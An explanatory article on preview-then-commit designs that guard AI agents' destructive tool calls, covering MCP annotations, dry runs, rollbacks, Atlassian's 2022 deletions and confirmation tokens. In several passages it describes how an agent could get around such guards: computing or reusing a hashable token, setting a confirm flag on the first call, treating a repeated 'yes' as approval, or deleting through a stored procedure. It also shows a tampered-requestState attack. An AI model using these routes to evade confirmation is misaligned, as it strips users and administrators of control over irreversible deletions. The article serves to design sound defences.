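# Preview-then-commit designs for destructive operations by AI agents

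## What it means to preview a deletion before committing it

Preview-then-commit is a software design in which an AI agent deletes or overwrites data in two calls. The preview reports exactly what a deletion would remove, without removing anything. The commit then deletes only the items that the preview listed. Command-line programs have long had a looser version, the dry run, which reports a command's effects without applying them. With agents, a language model writes the command, and it can get a filter wrong and run the command a moment later with nobody watching.

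### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

Here, an agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, with some freedom over which calls to make. A tool is a function that software offers to the model, such as "list accounts" or "delete accounts". *PROVISO* (2026), a paper on agent security, describes the agent's work as a loop. The model reads the history so far (the user's request and the results of earlier calls) and proposes an action, a separate program called the executor runs it, and the result joins the history. The model only produces text that names a tool and its arguments. Other software or a person can still stop the call before the executor runs it, in a gap that *PROVISO* calls the commitment point. A preview gives them information for deciding whether to stop it.

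Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. A program called the server offers the tools, and the client, which is part of the AI application, requests a list of them with a name, description and input format for each. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the call with the model's arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. The chapter recommends but does not require that a human be able to deny any call, and the specification leaves the design of this control to whoever builds the client.

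The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a server that must keep state between two calls now returns an explicit identifier, or handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The revision also changed how a server requests input during a call, such as a user's confirmation. The client now resends the original call with the answer included.

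A destructive operation is a change that removes or overwrites data and is hard or impossible to reverse. Agents can often perform one very easily. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* for Dataproc, a data-processing service, includes a tool named `delete_session` whose only required argument is the name of the session. Use of tools that make changes has also grown. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, in which the share of usage going to tools that modify an outside environment rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Many of those modifications are presumably harmless.

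### Labels that inform and do not enforce

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server's developer can attach annotations to each tool, and two of these are relevant to deletion. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that can do more than add data. If the developer omits these hints, the MCP documentation page *Class ToolAnnotations* advises clients to assume that the tool makes changes and that they may be destructive.

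Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. The hints can't block a call. As Model Context Protocol (2026) wrote in a March blog post, "They aren't enforcement." A malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations from any server they have no reason to trust. Blocking calls requires a separate control. According to Google Cloud's *Use the Database Migration Service remote MCP server*, administrators on Google's cloud can write access policies that allow or deny calls based on a tool's read-only attribute. The access system enforces these policies, but they still depend on someone having labelled the tool correctly.

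Many tools have no label showing whether they are destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) took a census of 98,291 tools in July 2026. Only 12.9% had a destructive-or-not label in a place where it had any meaning, and 3.1% were explicitly labelled destructive. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two coders reviewed 40 code repositories and, after settling their disagreements, classified 319 of 1,519 tools, or 21%, as destructive. The two samples differ in kind, so the 21% and 3.1% figures can't be compared precisely, but 3.1% seems unlikely to be close to the real share.

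Better labelling still wouldn't show how much a particular call would delete, because an annotation describes the tool and doesn't change between calls. A tool has the same `destructiveHint` whether a call deletes one account or ten thousand. To tell those calls apart, someone has to work out what each would do to the current data.

### The same deletion in one call and in two

A hypothetical company keeps 10,000 customer accounts in one database table and asks an agent to delete every account unused for 365 days. There are 214 such accounts, with 1,900 orders attached.

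| | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| First call | `delete_accounts(where="days_unused >= 365")` | `preview_delete_accounts(where="days_unused >= 365")` |
| Result | "214 deleted" | 214 account numbers with the date of last use, 1,900 attached orders, and the identifier `batch-71` |
| Accounts left in the table | 9,786 | 10,000 |
| Second call | none | `commit_delete_accounts(batch="batch-71")` |
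| Result | none | "214 deleted" |
| Accounts left at the end | 9,786 | 9,786 |

When the agent gets everything right, both columns end in the same place and the two-call version only takes longer. If the agent writes the comparison the wrong way round, as `days_unused < 365`, the one-call tool deletes the 9,786 accounts that customers are using, and the first sign of trouble is the number in the result. The two-call tool returns a list of those 9,786 accounts, most of the company's customers, and deletes nothing. This protects the accounts only if someone or something reads the list before the commit, which doesn't happen when an inattentive agent sends the preview straight back to the server.

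The less obvious difference is that the orders never come up in the one-call version. Depending on how the company set up its database, 1,900 orders may be deleted along with the accounts, remain but refer to customers who no longer exist, or block the deletion.

### Five conditions

Naming one tool "preview" and another "delete" does not give a company this protection. The design counts as preview-then-commit only if all of the following hold:

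1. The preview changes nothing.
2. The preview lists the whole batch, that is, every item the commit would affect.
3. The commit accepts only that batch.
4. The batch is still valid at the moment of the commit.
5. The agent has no other route to the same deletion.

A preview should change nothing, but that rule is too strict if read literally. The MCP documentation defines read-only tools as tools that create, update or delete no data in any system. Under that definition, a preview is not read-only if the server stores `batch-71` so that the commit can look it up. The sensible reading is that a preview must not change the data it reports on or anything that depends on that data. The server may therefore store a list of account numbers during a preview, but it may not email 214 customers to say their accounts are about to close.

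Many dry runs don't list everything that would be deleted. The SQL tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* for BigQuery, a data warehouse, has an optional dry-run setting, off by default, that returns statistics such as how many bytes the query would process. These help predict the bill but don't show which rows would be deleted. Agent First CLI's *Signal Danger*, a guide for people who write command-line tools, proposes that a preview report the number and types of resources a deletion would affect, so that reviewers don't have to count them. A count would expose the reversed comparison, because the reviewer would see 9,786 instead of 214. It wouldn't expose a filter that reads the wrong date column and selects 214 of the wrong customers, so the preview also needs to identify what would be deleted. The chat prototype in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026)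 lists every proposed item before making a bulk change to settings.

Existing products are often weakest at limiting a deletion to the items previewed. The server in Microsoft's *Data manipulation language (DML) tools in SQL MCP Server* offers `read_records` and `delete_record` as separate tools, and a careful agent will read before deleting. But the delete tool requires only a row's primary key (its unique identifier) and the right permissions, so an agent can delete a row it hasn't read. Another approach is to tell the model to preview first. PolicyLayer, a company that sells a filter for MCP calls, reproduces the description of a tool called `preview_bulk_delete`, which shows the online forms that a bulk deletion would remove. The description includes the instruction "USE THIS FIRST", which a model may or may not follow. The preview becomes mandatory if the deletion tool rejects any batch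 that did not come from one, for example by requiring a confirmation token, a value that only the preview returns.

A correct preview can become outdated before the deletion is committed. If one of the 214 customers logs in while a manager is reading the preview, that account is no longer unused and should stay. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why an agent's view of the data falls behind: copies of a database lag, a request times out after the write has gone through, and other people change the same records. Some tools already guard against this in part. `delete_agent`, a tool in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* for another of its services, accepts an etag, a marker that changes whenever the item does. The server blocks the deletion if the etag is outdated, but the etag is optional, and without one the server deletes the item regardless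 of what anyone changed in the meantime.

A tool's author cannot meet the last condition alone. An agent with access to a command line can run `kubectl delete namespace production`, which *Signal Danger* points out removes a whole group of running services and their settings without a prompt. A preview in another tool does not prevent this, however well it is built. Administrators have to close such routes through permissions, and it is easy to leave one open. Microsoft's server lets an administrator switch off `delete_record`, which removes the tool from the agent's list and prevents the agent from calling it. But the same server has a tool for running stored procedures, which are small programs kept inside the database. If one of them purges old accounts and the agent's role may run it, the agent can still delete those accounts with one call.

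### Designs that look similar

The design closest to preview-then-commit is a single delete tool with a confirmation flag. Glama's *batch_delete_tasks*, an entry in a directory of MCP tools, documents one for a task manager. The agent supplies a filter, the tool does a dry run by default, and a real deletion requires `confirm=true`. This default is good because an agent that forgets the setting gets a preview. But an agent can follow the stated rule and still skip the preview by turning off the dry run and setting `confirm=true` in its first call. The same model writes the filter and sets the flag, so the flag isn't an independent check on a bad filter. Even an agent that previews first has to send its filter again, and the filter can match different tasks the second time.

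A confirmation from the user is worth more than one from the model. In the Model Context Protocol's July announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase welcomed the new mid-call requests because they would let Supabase's tools check with the user before running "a query that would delete data". A user who sees only the query still doesn't have a preview, and can easily misread a filter such as `days_unused < 365` when approving it.

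Agents also write plans in prose, such as "I will delete the 214 inactive accounts and leave the rest". The model writes that number itself, perhaps from a query it ran some time ago or from a miscount, whereas in a preview the server computes it from the table. Nothing ensures that the agent's next call will match the plan, either.

A read-only mode removes the commit altogether. This is safer than any preview, but the 214 accounts stay in place until a person deletes them some other way. About 17% of users turn on the read-only mode offered by the code-hosting company GitHub, according to Model Context Protocol's March post.

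Undo, unlike a preview, works after the damage is done. Salesforce's *SObject Deletes* describes a server through which agents can find and delete customer records. Deleted records go to a recycle bin, from which a person can restore them in the ordinary Salesforce interface, but the agent has no MCP tool for restoring them. *Cordon* (2026), a paper on grouping an agent's actions into transactions, describes a trade-off in when to check those actions. Early checks can block an effect before it does harm, while later checks can inspect more of the agent's actual behaviour but may be too late to prevent anything irreversible. A company can sensibly have both a preview and a form of undo, such as soft delete, where the system only marks data as deleted for a waiting period. Neither replaces the other, because undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time.

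Two-phase commit, finally, shares little with the pattern except part of its name. It is a procedure for databases spread over several machines. A coordinating program asks each machine whether it can make a given change, and each one prepares the change and votes yes or no. The coordinator orders them all to commit if every vote is yes, and otherwise they all abandon the change. This keeps one machine from applying a change that another has dropped, but no step checks whether the change is a good idea. Given the reversed comparison, every working machine would vote yes, and they would all delete the 9,786 accounts.

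## How a preview is computed and what it can miss

The more of a deletion the software carries out to produce a preview, the more the preview can show. Previews range from a guess by the model, with nothing run, to a full deletion that the database performs and then undoes. Much of what a weak preview misses comes from cascading deletes, which automatically remove rows in other tables that refer to a deleted row, and triggers, which are small programs that the database runs whenever a row changes.

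| Kind of preview, weakest first | What runs | Cascading deletes | Triggers and server rules | Permission to delete | Effects outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | Nothing | Only if the model thinks of them | Only if the model thinks of them | Untested | Only if the model thinks of them |
| Count or list of matching items | A read | Only if the tool's author added a query for them | Missed | Untested | Missed |
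| Server check that stops before saving | The server's checks | Often missed | Mostly covered | Usually tested | Missed |
| Deletion that the database rolls back | The deletion itself | Covered, if something counts them | Covered | Tested | Missed, and some may really happen |

### Predictions and lists

A model's prediction is no more reliable than its prose plans, because the same mistake can produce both the command and the description. A model that takes `days_unused < 365` to mean inactive accounts will also describe the result as inactive accounts. The prediction is still useful to compare with a real count. If the agent predicts about 200 accounts and the server counts 9,786, a tool can stop the operation before anyone works out which number is wrong.

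A list comes from the data itself. For the company with 10,000 customer accounts, one query produces it:

```sql
SELECT id, name, last_used
FROM accounts
WHERE days_unused >= 365;
```

This returns 214 rows. It reads only the accounts table, so the 1,900 attached orders don't appear. However, it can run under a database login without permission to delete anything, an advantage the stronger previews mostly lack.

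Many commands in PowerShell, Microsoft's command language for administrators, can list the changes they would make without making them. In a folder of three files, `Remove-Item -Path * -WhatIf` prints a line for each file with its full path and removes none of them. Kevin Marquette explains in *Everything you wanted to know about ShouldProcess* that a command calls a function named `ShouldProcess` just before making a change. If the user has added `-WhatIf`, the function prints a description of the change and returns false, and the command skips the change. Marquette puts this call as close to the change as possible so that the set-up and validation code still runs during a preview and the user sees any errors in it.

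All of this depends on whoever wrote the command. The `-WhatIf` setting also doesn't carry over when a script module (a package of PowerShell functions) calls a function in another script module, and most packages people write or download are script modules. An administrator or agent can therefore run an unfamiliar script with `-WhatIf`, expecting a preview, and have an inner command make real changes. Marquette considers this very dangerous and advises authors to pass the setting on explicitly in every call.

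Some developers write a separate preview for a particular deletion. *Manual Batch Deletion*, a manual page for a system that analyses internet domains, describes a read-only request that returns row counts and affected snapshots before an administrator deletes a group of test runs. The real deletion removes rows from twelve tables. Developers have to update a preview like this by hand when the deletion changes. If they add a thirteenth table to the deletion and forget to update the preview, it will omit that table but still look complete.

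### Checks by the real server

A server can keep preview code and execution code from diverging by putting the preview through the same steps as the real request. Kubernetes, which runs services across groups of machines and is controlled with `kubectl` commands, has a dry run of this kind. Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) announced the beta version. The server fills in default values, validates the request and passes it through the admission controllers, which are programs that can alter or reject a request. It then returns the result without saving it. According to the design document, Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the storage layer returns success without storing the object.

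Admission controllers can have side effects. The quota controller subtracts each request from the amount still available, so running it unchanged in a dry run would use up quota for an object that was never created. Kubernetes had to adapt its built-in controllers to avoid such effects. For custom controllers, the server fails the dry run unless the author has declared that the controller has no side effects. This may annoy administrators, but refusing a preview is much better than letting it change something.

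The `--dry-run` flag in `kubectl` also has a weaker setting, `client`, which prints the object it would have sent but doesn't send it, so the server never applies its rules. The `server` setting runs the checks above. An agent that has learned only that "dry run" is safe can easily pick the wrong setting.

Even a server-side dry run shows little of what a deletion triggers. The Kubernetes documentation describes real deletion as two phases. In the first, the server records a deletion time on the object, and separate programs then do their clean-up in any order. Once the last of them has finished, the server removes the object. A dry run never stores the deletion time, so the clean-up doesn't start and the response can't include it. Kubernetes empties a namespace through this clean-up, so a dry run of `kubectl delete namespace production` can succeed without listing any of the services that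 the real command would remove.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has a what-if operation that previews the changes that would result from deploying a file describing a set of cloud resources. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* says the operation "predicts" these changes, and the prediction can be wrong in both directions. For example, it can list a property as deleted when Azure will reset it to its default value, an error Microsoft calls noise. A reviewer who has learned that some listed deletions never happen may well approve one that will.

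A worse problem is that what-if can fail to evaluate some resources. It expands nested templates (files included within other files) until it reaches 500 templates, 800 resource groups or five minutes, then marks everything left over as "Ignore". The same label also describes a resource that exists, isn't in the file and won't change, so a reader can't tell from the label whether a resource will stay the same or was never evaluated. In rarer cases, what-if can't analyse a module and drops all of its resources from the results. Recent versions of the command-line tools display a warning when this happens, but others, such as version 2.74.0 of the Azure command line, omit the module silently.

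Kubernetes requires the same authorization for a dry run as for the real request, and Azure's what-if by default requires permission to deploy the resources. This makes the preview more accurate, because someone who isn't allowed to delete an item finds out early. It also means an agent that runs these previews under its own login must already have permission to delete. Azure now has a setting that checks only for read permission on each resource, but the preview then doesn't show whether the deployment is allowed.

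### Deleting and rolling back

Databases can go further and perform the deletion. A transaction is a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together. `BEGIN` opens one, and `ROLLBACK` discards everything since. If the company's database holds 52,300 orders in total, a trial deletion looks like this, with each result on the right:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;                    -- 52,300
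DELETE FROM accounts WHERE days_unused >= 365;  -- DELETE 214
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;                    -- 50,400
ROLLBACK;
```

The drop from 52,300 to 50,400 is the 1,900 orders. After the rollback, all of the accounts and orders are back. (On a busy system, a customer who places an order between the two counts will shift the difference slightly, unless the transaction uses a stricter isolation setting.)

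Without the two counts, the trial would show no more about the orders than the `SELECT` did, because the reply "DELETE 214" doesn't include them. Perlov (2016), in *BUG #14421*, reported this omission as a fault in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. He created seven rows, five of which referred to row 2, then deleted row 2 and asked for a list of the deleted rows. PostgreSQL deleted six rows and listed one. David Johnston replied that this was correct, since only one row had matched the command. He had already defended the same behaviour in *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows* (2011), arguing that if the count included cascaded rows, someone who read "DELETE 1000" couldn't tell whether the filter was wrong or 999 rows had been deleted by cascade. He suggested reporting the cascaded rows in a separate notice. A preview should likewise give one count for the rows the filter matches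 and another for the rows that would be deleted by cascade.

What happens to the orders depends on a rule that the database's designer attached to the link between the tables. Supabase's *Cascade Deletes* lists five such rules, and three of them are enough to show the range:

| Rule | Reply to the trial `DELETE` | Total orders afterwards | Orders with no account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CASCADE` | DELETE 214 | 50,400 | 0 |
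| `SET NULL` | DELETE 214 | 52,300 | 1,900 |
| `RESTRICT` | Error, nothing deleted | 52,300 | 0 |

Under `SET NULL`, the total number of orders doesn't change, so a preview that only compares totals would show no effect on orders, even though 1,900 of them are no longer linked to a customer. The tool's author has to know to count those orders too.

The trial deletion does best with triggers. According to the *DELETE* page of the PostgreSQL manual, the number of deleted rows can be lower than the number that matched, because a trigger can suppress individual deletions. If the company has a trigger that protects three accounts involved in a lawsuit, the `SELECT` still shows 214, while the trial returns "DELETE 211". Adding `RETURNING id, name` to the command lists the 211 accounts.

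Unlike a plain `SELECT`, the trial locks the rows it deletes, and PostgreSQL holds those locks until the transaction ends. Other users can still read the rows but can't change them. If one of the 214 customers logs in during the trial, the system's update to the date of last use has to wait. The tool therefore has to roll back at once, before a manager reads the results, unless it runs the trial on a separate copy of the database.

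A rollback also doesn't undo everything. Tom Lane, in *Re: Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion* (2020), opposed a proposed PostgreSQL setting partly because "Not all side-effects of a query can be rolled back." Even inside the database, if a trigger resets a sequence, the counter that PostgreSQL uses to number new rows, the reset survives the rollback, according to the PostgreSQL documentation. A trigger that sends an email or calls another company's service is a bigger problem, because the message has gone by the time the rollback runs. PostgreSQL has no equivalent of the Kubernetes rule that fails a dry run when side effects are possible, so someone has to read the triggers before relying on a trial deletion.

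Other effects come from application code that runs outside the transaction, so the trial misses them. In the domain-analysis system in *Manual Batch Deletion*, the server cancels running jobs before it opens the delete transaction and refreshes each affected domain's latest results after the commit. A rolled-back transaction would include neither step. If a job doesn't stop within five seconds, the real deletion fails, even if the preview was accurate.

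A trial deletion also needs permission to delete, and it differs from a real one only in ending with `ROLLBACK` instead of `COMMIT`. It's reasonable to give that permission to a tool and not let the agent write SQL. The tool then supplies `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK`, and the agent supplies the number of days. If the tool instead inserts filter text written by the agent into the SQL, a filter containing `COMMIT;` could end the transaction early and make the deletion permanent.

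PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` is a similar trap because its name suggests that it only describes a statement. `EXPLAIN` alone does only that, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement to measure its performance. Arch Linux's copy of the manual warns about this and recommends the same `BEGIN` and `ROLLBACK` wrapper.

### What a useful preview displays

A preview can collect the right information and still make it hard to see. In an example from Azure's documentation, a deployment removes a subnet and an owner tag from one virtual network and widens the network's address range. The last line of the preview reads "Resource changes: 1 to modify." That is accurate, because Azure treats the subnet as a property of the network, but a person or an agent that reads only this line won't learn that the subnet will be deleted. The shorter of the two output formats doesn't show the subnet at all.

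For the 214 accounts, a preview might begin like this:

```text
Environment:   production, customer database
Delete:        214 customer accounts, out of 10,000
Also deletes:  1,900 orders
Reversible:    no, except by restoring last night's backup
Not checked:   files and emails held outside the database

Account 1041   Harbour Bakery     last used 2025-09-30
Account 2290   Lindqvist Dental   last used 2025-09-28
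...
```

The environment comes first because the same command can be routine on a test database and disastrous on the live one. Adding "out of 10,000" would make 9,786 look alarming even to a reader who didn't know how many accounts to expect. The names let a reader notice a customer who phoned yesterday, and the identifiers distinguish customers with the same name. Developers are probably most likely to leave out the line listing what the tool didn't check, but without it, a reader who sees no mention of emails will assume there are none.

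### Atlassian's 883 sites

In April 2022 the software company Atlassian deleted 883 customer sites by mistake. No AI agent was involved, but Atlassian's review of the incident is detailed enough to test these ideas on (Atlassian, 2022). The company had wanted to remove an old app called Insight from sites that no longer needed it, but the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the apps. The deletion interface accepted both kinds of identifier and deleted the matching app or site, without warning which it was about to delete.

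The usual precautions didn't catch the error. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which interface it called and how, but not what the identifiers referred to. The test environment didn't contain those identifiers, so a test there couldn't have exposed the problem. A first run on 30 live sites succeeded because its list predated the mix-up and contained real app identifiers. The full run started at 07:38 UTC on 5 April and took 23 minutes. Atlassian's monitoring detected nothing because the deletions went through a standard workflow, and the first sign of trouble was a customer's support ticket at 07:46.

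A preview showing the type and name of each item would have exposed the mistake, provided that the interface looked up each identifier in the live system and someone read the result. "Site: example.atlassian.net" would be hard to miss on the first line of a list where the reader expected "App: Insight". A count would not have helped, because the team presumably expected to remove one app from each of 883 sites, and a count of sites would also have shown 883. A list of bare identifiers would have been little better, since the script already contained one and passed review.

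A list of dependents would have made it even more obvious. An Atlassian site contains a customer's products, such as the issue tracker Jira, along with its users and permissions. The script also deleted the contact details that Atlassian's support system relied on, and the standard support form required a valid site address, so most affected customers couldn't use the form to report that their site was gone. A preview might easily have missed this dependency, because it ran through a different department's software and a developer would have had to think of it in advance.

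A preview needs to show more about reversibility than a yes or no. In an early statement quoted in TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022), Atlassian said that the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, and that it ran in the wrong mode. A preview that displayed the mode would have given reviewers a second chance to catch the error. But Atlassian had backups, and it eventually reported that no customer had lost more than five minutes of data. "Reversible: yes" would therefore have been true but badly misleading, because Atlassian knew how to restore one site and had no automated way to restore hundreds. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours per group of sites, and some of the 775 affected customers waited up to 14 days. For a large deletion, a preview should give the expected time to restore the whole batch.

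### Previews that leave a mark

Tableau makes software for charts and dashboards, and its tool for deleting a data source shows much of what the Atlassian script didn't. According to Tableau's *Delete Datasource*, the preview returns the data source's name, project and owner. As a warning, it also lists the workbooks and data flows that depend on the source, which remain after the deletion but lose their data and may break. If the service that looks up these dependents is unavailable, the preview notes this and still allows the deletion. This choice is debatable because it lets an administrator proceed during a fault, but an agent may treat "not checked" the same as "none found". A stricter tool would refuse to delete the source until the check works.

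The preview also adds a tag, `pending-deletion` by default, which other people can see in Tableau and someone can remove later. A colleague who uses the data source may notice the tag and object, which a read-only preview would not make possible. But an agent exploring what it might delete leaves a tag on every item it previews. If the company has another process that deletes items with that tag, previewing an item can lead to its deletion. Teams that use tags to trigger deletion should keep a separate one for items that someone has approved.

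Tableau's preview breaks the strict rule that a preview must not change the data it reports on, although the harm is small and reversible. It is also harder to label, because preview and deletion are two modes of the same tool and must share a single `destructiveHint`. A client that asks for confirmation before running any destructive tool will therefore also ask before the preview.

A preview tool can be mislabelled as dangerous even if it only reads data. PolicyLayer's catalogue entry for *previewDelete* describes a PostgreSQL tool that shows which rows a command would delete "without actually deleting them", yet it rates the tool as a critical risk and recommends hiding it from agents. Nothing in the description supports that rating, which may come from the word "delete" in the name. If an administrator followed the advice but left another deletion tool available, agents could still delete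 rows but could no longer use this tool to preview the deletion.

### Previews too long to read in full

A list of 214 accounts is readable, but one of 9,786 is too long. The tool may return it in pages, or the agent's software may cut it off after a certain length, and the agent then sees perhaps the first 50 names. If the list is sorted by account number, those names may look ordinary.

Several fixes are simple. The server should compute totals over the whole batch and put them at the top, where truncation can't remove them. It should state "showing 50 of 9,786" so that nobody mistakes the excerpt for the full list. It can also sort the list so that the items most likely to be mistakes come first. With the reversed comparison, putting the most recently used accounts first would fill the first page with customers who had logged in that morning. If the list is too long to display, the full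 version can go into a file that a person or a program can search. A tool that couldn't finish the list should refuse to offer the batch for deletion.

The person approving the deletion may see even less than the agent does. Tableau's tool instructs the agent to tell the user which data source it is about to delete and what depends on it, but leaves the wording to the model. If the agent condenses two pages of warnings to "this removes an unused data source", the user is again relying on the model's description, however carefully the server computed the preview. The client can prevent this by displaying the server's output directly, next to the agent's description.

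## Tying the commit to the batch that was previewed

An accurate preview of 214 accounts is not a safeguard if the next call can delete a different set. The server therefore needs a binding, a technical link that limits the commit to the previewed batch. This section lists the common kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the commit presents | What the agent can still do wrongly |
|---|---|
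| A flag such as `confirm=true` | Delete anything in its first call |
| A token computable from the item's identifier | Skip the preview by computing the token or using an old one |
| A random one-time token, with the arguments repeated | Delete items that began to match the filter after the preview |
| A signed token, with the arguments repeated | Use the token several times before it expires |
| The identifier of a batch that the server stored | Commit the wrong batch when several are open |

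None of these makes an agent read the preview. Agent First CLI recommends one-time tokens but calls them "a convention that enables enforcement, not enforcement itself". A binding limits what the commit can delete but doesn't establish that anyone approved the deletion.

### Tokens that an agent can compute

A flag alone doesn't connect the two calls. Tableau's tool for deleting workbooks (files of charts and dashboards) adds a confirmation token, which the preview returns and the delete call must include along with `confirm: true`. According to Tableau's *Delete Workbook*, the token is `sha256(siteId:workbookId)`. SHA-256 is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The calculation involves no secret, so anyone who knows the two identifiers can produce the token without running the preview.

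Tableau acknowledges in its documentation that the token "does not prove the preview/tag step actually ran" and that a guarantee would require the server to store something between the calls. Earlier on the same page, Tableau says the token "enforces that a preview ran", but this is true only if the agent follows the instruction not to compute the token itself.

A language model is unlikely to compute a SHA-256 hash correctly without tools, but an agent with a command line can do it in one short command. The agent may not need to compute the hash at all, because a workbook's token never changes. A token saved in its notes from last month's preview still works today, even if other people have since started to rely on the workbook.

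The fixed token does catch the common mistake of previewing one workbook and then trying to delete another, because the token doesn't match and the server refuses. That may be enough for a tool that deletes one workbook at a time, especially on Tableau Cloud, where deleted workbooks go to a recycle bin for a limited period. It would be a poor choice for bulk deletion, because a hash of the filter `days_unused >= 365` would stay the same even as the matching accounts changed from day to day.

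### One-time tokens kept by the server

MainWP makes software for managing many WordPress websites from one dashboard, and its MCP server uses a token that an agent can't compute. MainWP's *Safety & Permissions* goes through an example in which a user asks an agent to delete site 3:

1. The agent calls `delete_site_v1` with the site number and `confirm: true`.
2. Despite the flag, the server deletes nothing. It does a dry run and returns the site's details with a one-time token.
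3. The agent shows the user the site's name and address and asks for a decision.
4. If the user agrees, the agent calls the tool again with the same site number, `user_confirmed: true` and the token.
5. The server checks that the token belongs to this operation with these arguments and that the preview is less than five minutes old. It then deletes the site.

If the agent previews site 3 and then tries to delete site 4, the server returns the error `PREVIEW_REQUIRED`, according to MainWP's *Troubleshooting*. It returns the same error if the agent reuses a token. If the token is more than five minutes old, the error is `PREVIEW_EXPIRED`. MainWP applies the procedure to every tool unless its developer has explicitly marked it as non-destructive, so a forgotten label leads to an extra confirmation request rather than an unguarded deletion.

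This is a much better binding than Tableau's, but the token doesn't prove that a preview took place either. Some MainWP tools can't do a dry run, so the server issues a token with an empty preview, and the agent is supposed to describe the operation in its own words. For those tools, the token shows only that the agent made an earlier call with the same arguments. The agent also sets `user_confirmed: true` itself, so that part of the second call is an ordinary flag.

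An administrator can turn the procedure off for unattended work. The server then carries out the operation when the caller sends `confirm: true`. MainWP advises pairing this mode with a list of allowed tools, but warns that the list filters by tool name, not by which sites a call affects.

Tying the token to the arguments works well when the arguments name the items, as "site 3" does, but the items that match a filter can change between the preview and the commit. Suppose the customer-accounts tool worked this way. An agent previews `days_unused >= 365` at 23:58 and sees 214 accounts. At midnight, three more accounts reach 365 days. At 00:01 the agent commits with the same arguments and a valid token, and the server deletes 217 accounts. The short expiry makes this less likely, but to prevent it the server has to tie the token to the items themselves.

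Five minutes is also a short time for a manager to read 214 names. When a preview expires, MainWP suggests that the user say "yes, proceed" again, after which the agent fetches a fresh preview. The list may have changed, so the user should read the new preview before the agent commits. However, an agent could easily take the repeated "yes" as approval of a list that nobody has seen. A longer expiry would avoid some of these repeats but give the data more time to change.

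Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses stored tokens to enforce a longer sequence. In AWS's *Flexibility to Framework*, Kevon Mayers describes an MCP server through which agents create and change cloud resources. MCP has no built-in way to require that one tool run before another, so each of Mayers's tools issues a random token that the next tool requires. An agent has to start a session, generate the code for a resource and run a security scan before it can create anything. The server stores each token with its data and deletes it after use. If an agent invents or alters a token, the server won't find it in the store, and the call fails immediately. A designer could use the same chain to add a second check between a preview and a commit.

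Both servers keep their tokens in memory, so a restart erases them, as MainWP confirms for its own server. This is inconvenient but safe, since the agent just has to preview again. Running several copies of a server causes a similar problem, because the preview may reach one copy and the commit another that doesn't have the token. The copies then need a shared database to store the tokens.

### A confirmation for costs at Supabase

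Supabase's MCP server uses a confirmation ID to guard spending. According to the release notes, since version 0.3.0 an agent has to make three calls to create a project or a branch (a development copy of a project). `get_cost` returns the price, which the agent shares with the user. `confirm_cost` returns the confirmation ID. `create_project` or `create_branch` then fails without that ID.

According to the release notes, the user must accept the `confirm_cost` call. The user does this in the client, so a client that runs tools without asking would let the agent confirm the cost on its own. PolicyLayer's *confirm_cost* reproduces the tool's description, which instructs the model to ask the user and to call `get_cost` first, but the later tool enforces only the ID requirement.

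The pattern is easy to apply to deletion, with a list of accounts in place of the price. Supabase hasn't applied it to deletion in this server. Its list of tools describes `confirm_cost` as a requirement for creating a branch but includes no such requirement for `delete_branch`. These priorities look slightly odd, since a branch created by mistake costs some money, while a deleted one may have contained work that nobody saved elsewhere.

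### Signed tokens that need no storage

A server can avoid storing tokens by putting all the information in the token and signing it. The July 2026 revision of MCP uses this approach when a server needs to ask the user something during a call. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server can send a string called `requestState` with its question, and the client returns it unchanged when it resends the call with the answer. Any copy of the server can finish the call, because the second request contains everything it needs.

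The obvious danger is that the client changes `requestState`. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, gives an example in which a server plans to delete files a, b and c. It asks "Delete 3 files?" and records the file names and the current step in `requestState`. A malicious client replaces the names with `/etc/passwd`, a Linux system file, and changes the step from 1 to 2, so the server skips the confirmation and deletes that file. Encoding `requestState` in base64 doesn't prevent this, because anyone can decode it, edit it and encode it again.

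The usual protection is an HMAC, a hash that the server computes from the text and a secret key. When the text comes back, the server recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. Changing even one character changes the hash, and a client without the key can't compute the new one. Some servers use authenticated encryption, which also hides the contents. MCP requires such protection whenever the text affects permissions, access to resources or what the server does. It also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry and a hash of the request's main parameters.

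The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a client to use `requestState` only in the retry of a request. If preview and commit are separate tools, the preview tool therefore has to return its signed token as a handle. MCP found that handles work better than hidden session state because the model can see them.

For a bulk deletion, the token could have this form:

```text
h     = SHA-256(sorted item identifiers)
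p     = encode(operation, arguments, h, user, data version, expiry)
token = p + HMAC(secret key, p)
```

At the commit, the server recomputes the HMAC and rejects the token if it doesn't match. It compares the token's operation, arguments and user with those of the current call, and checks the expiry and the data version. Then it runs the filter again, sorts the identifiers of everything that matches and computes their hash. If the hash differs from `h`, at least one item has joined or left the batch, and the server refuses the commit.

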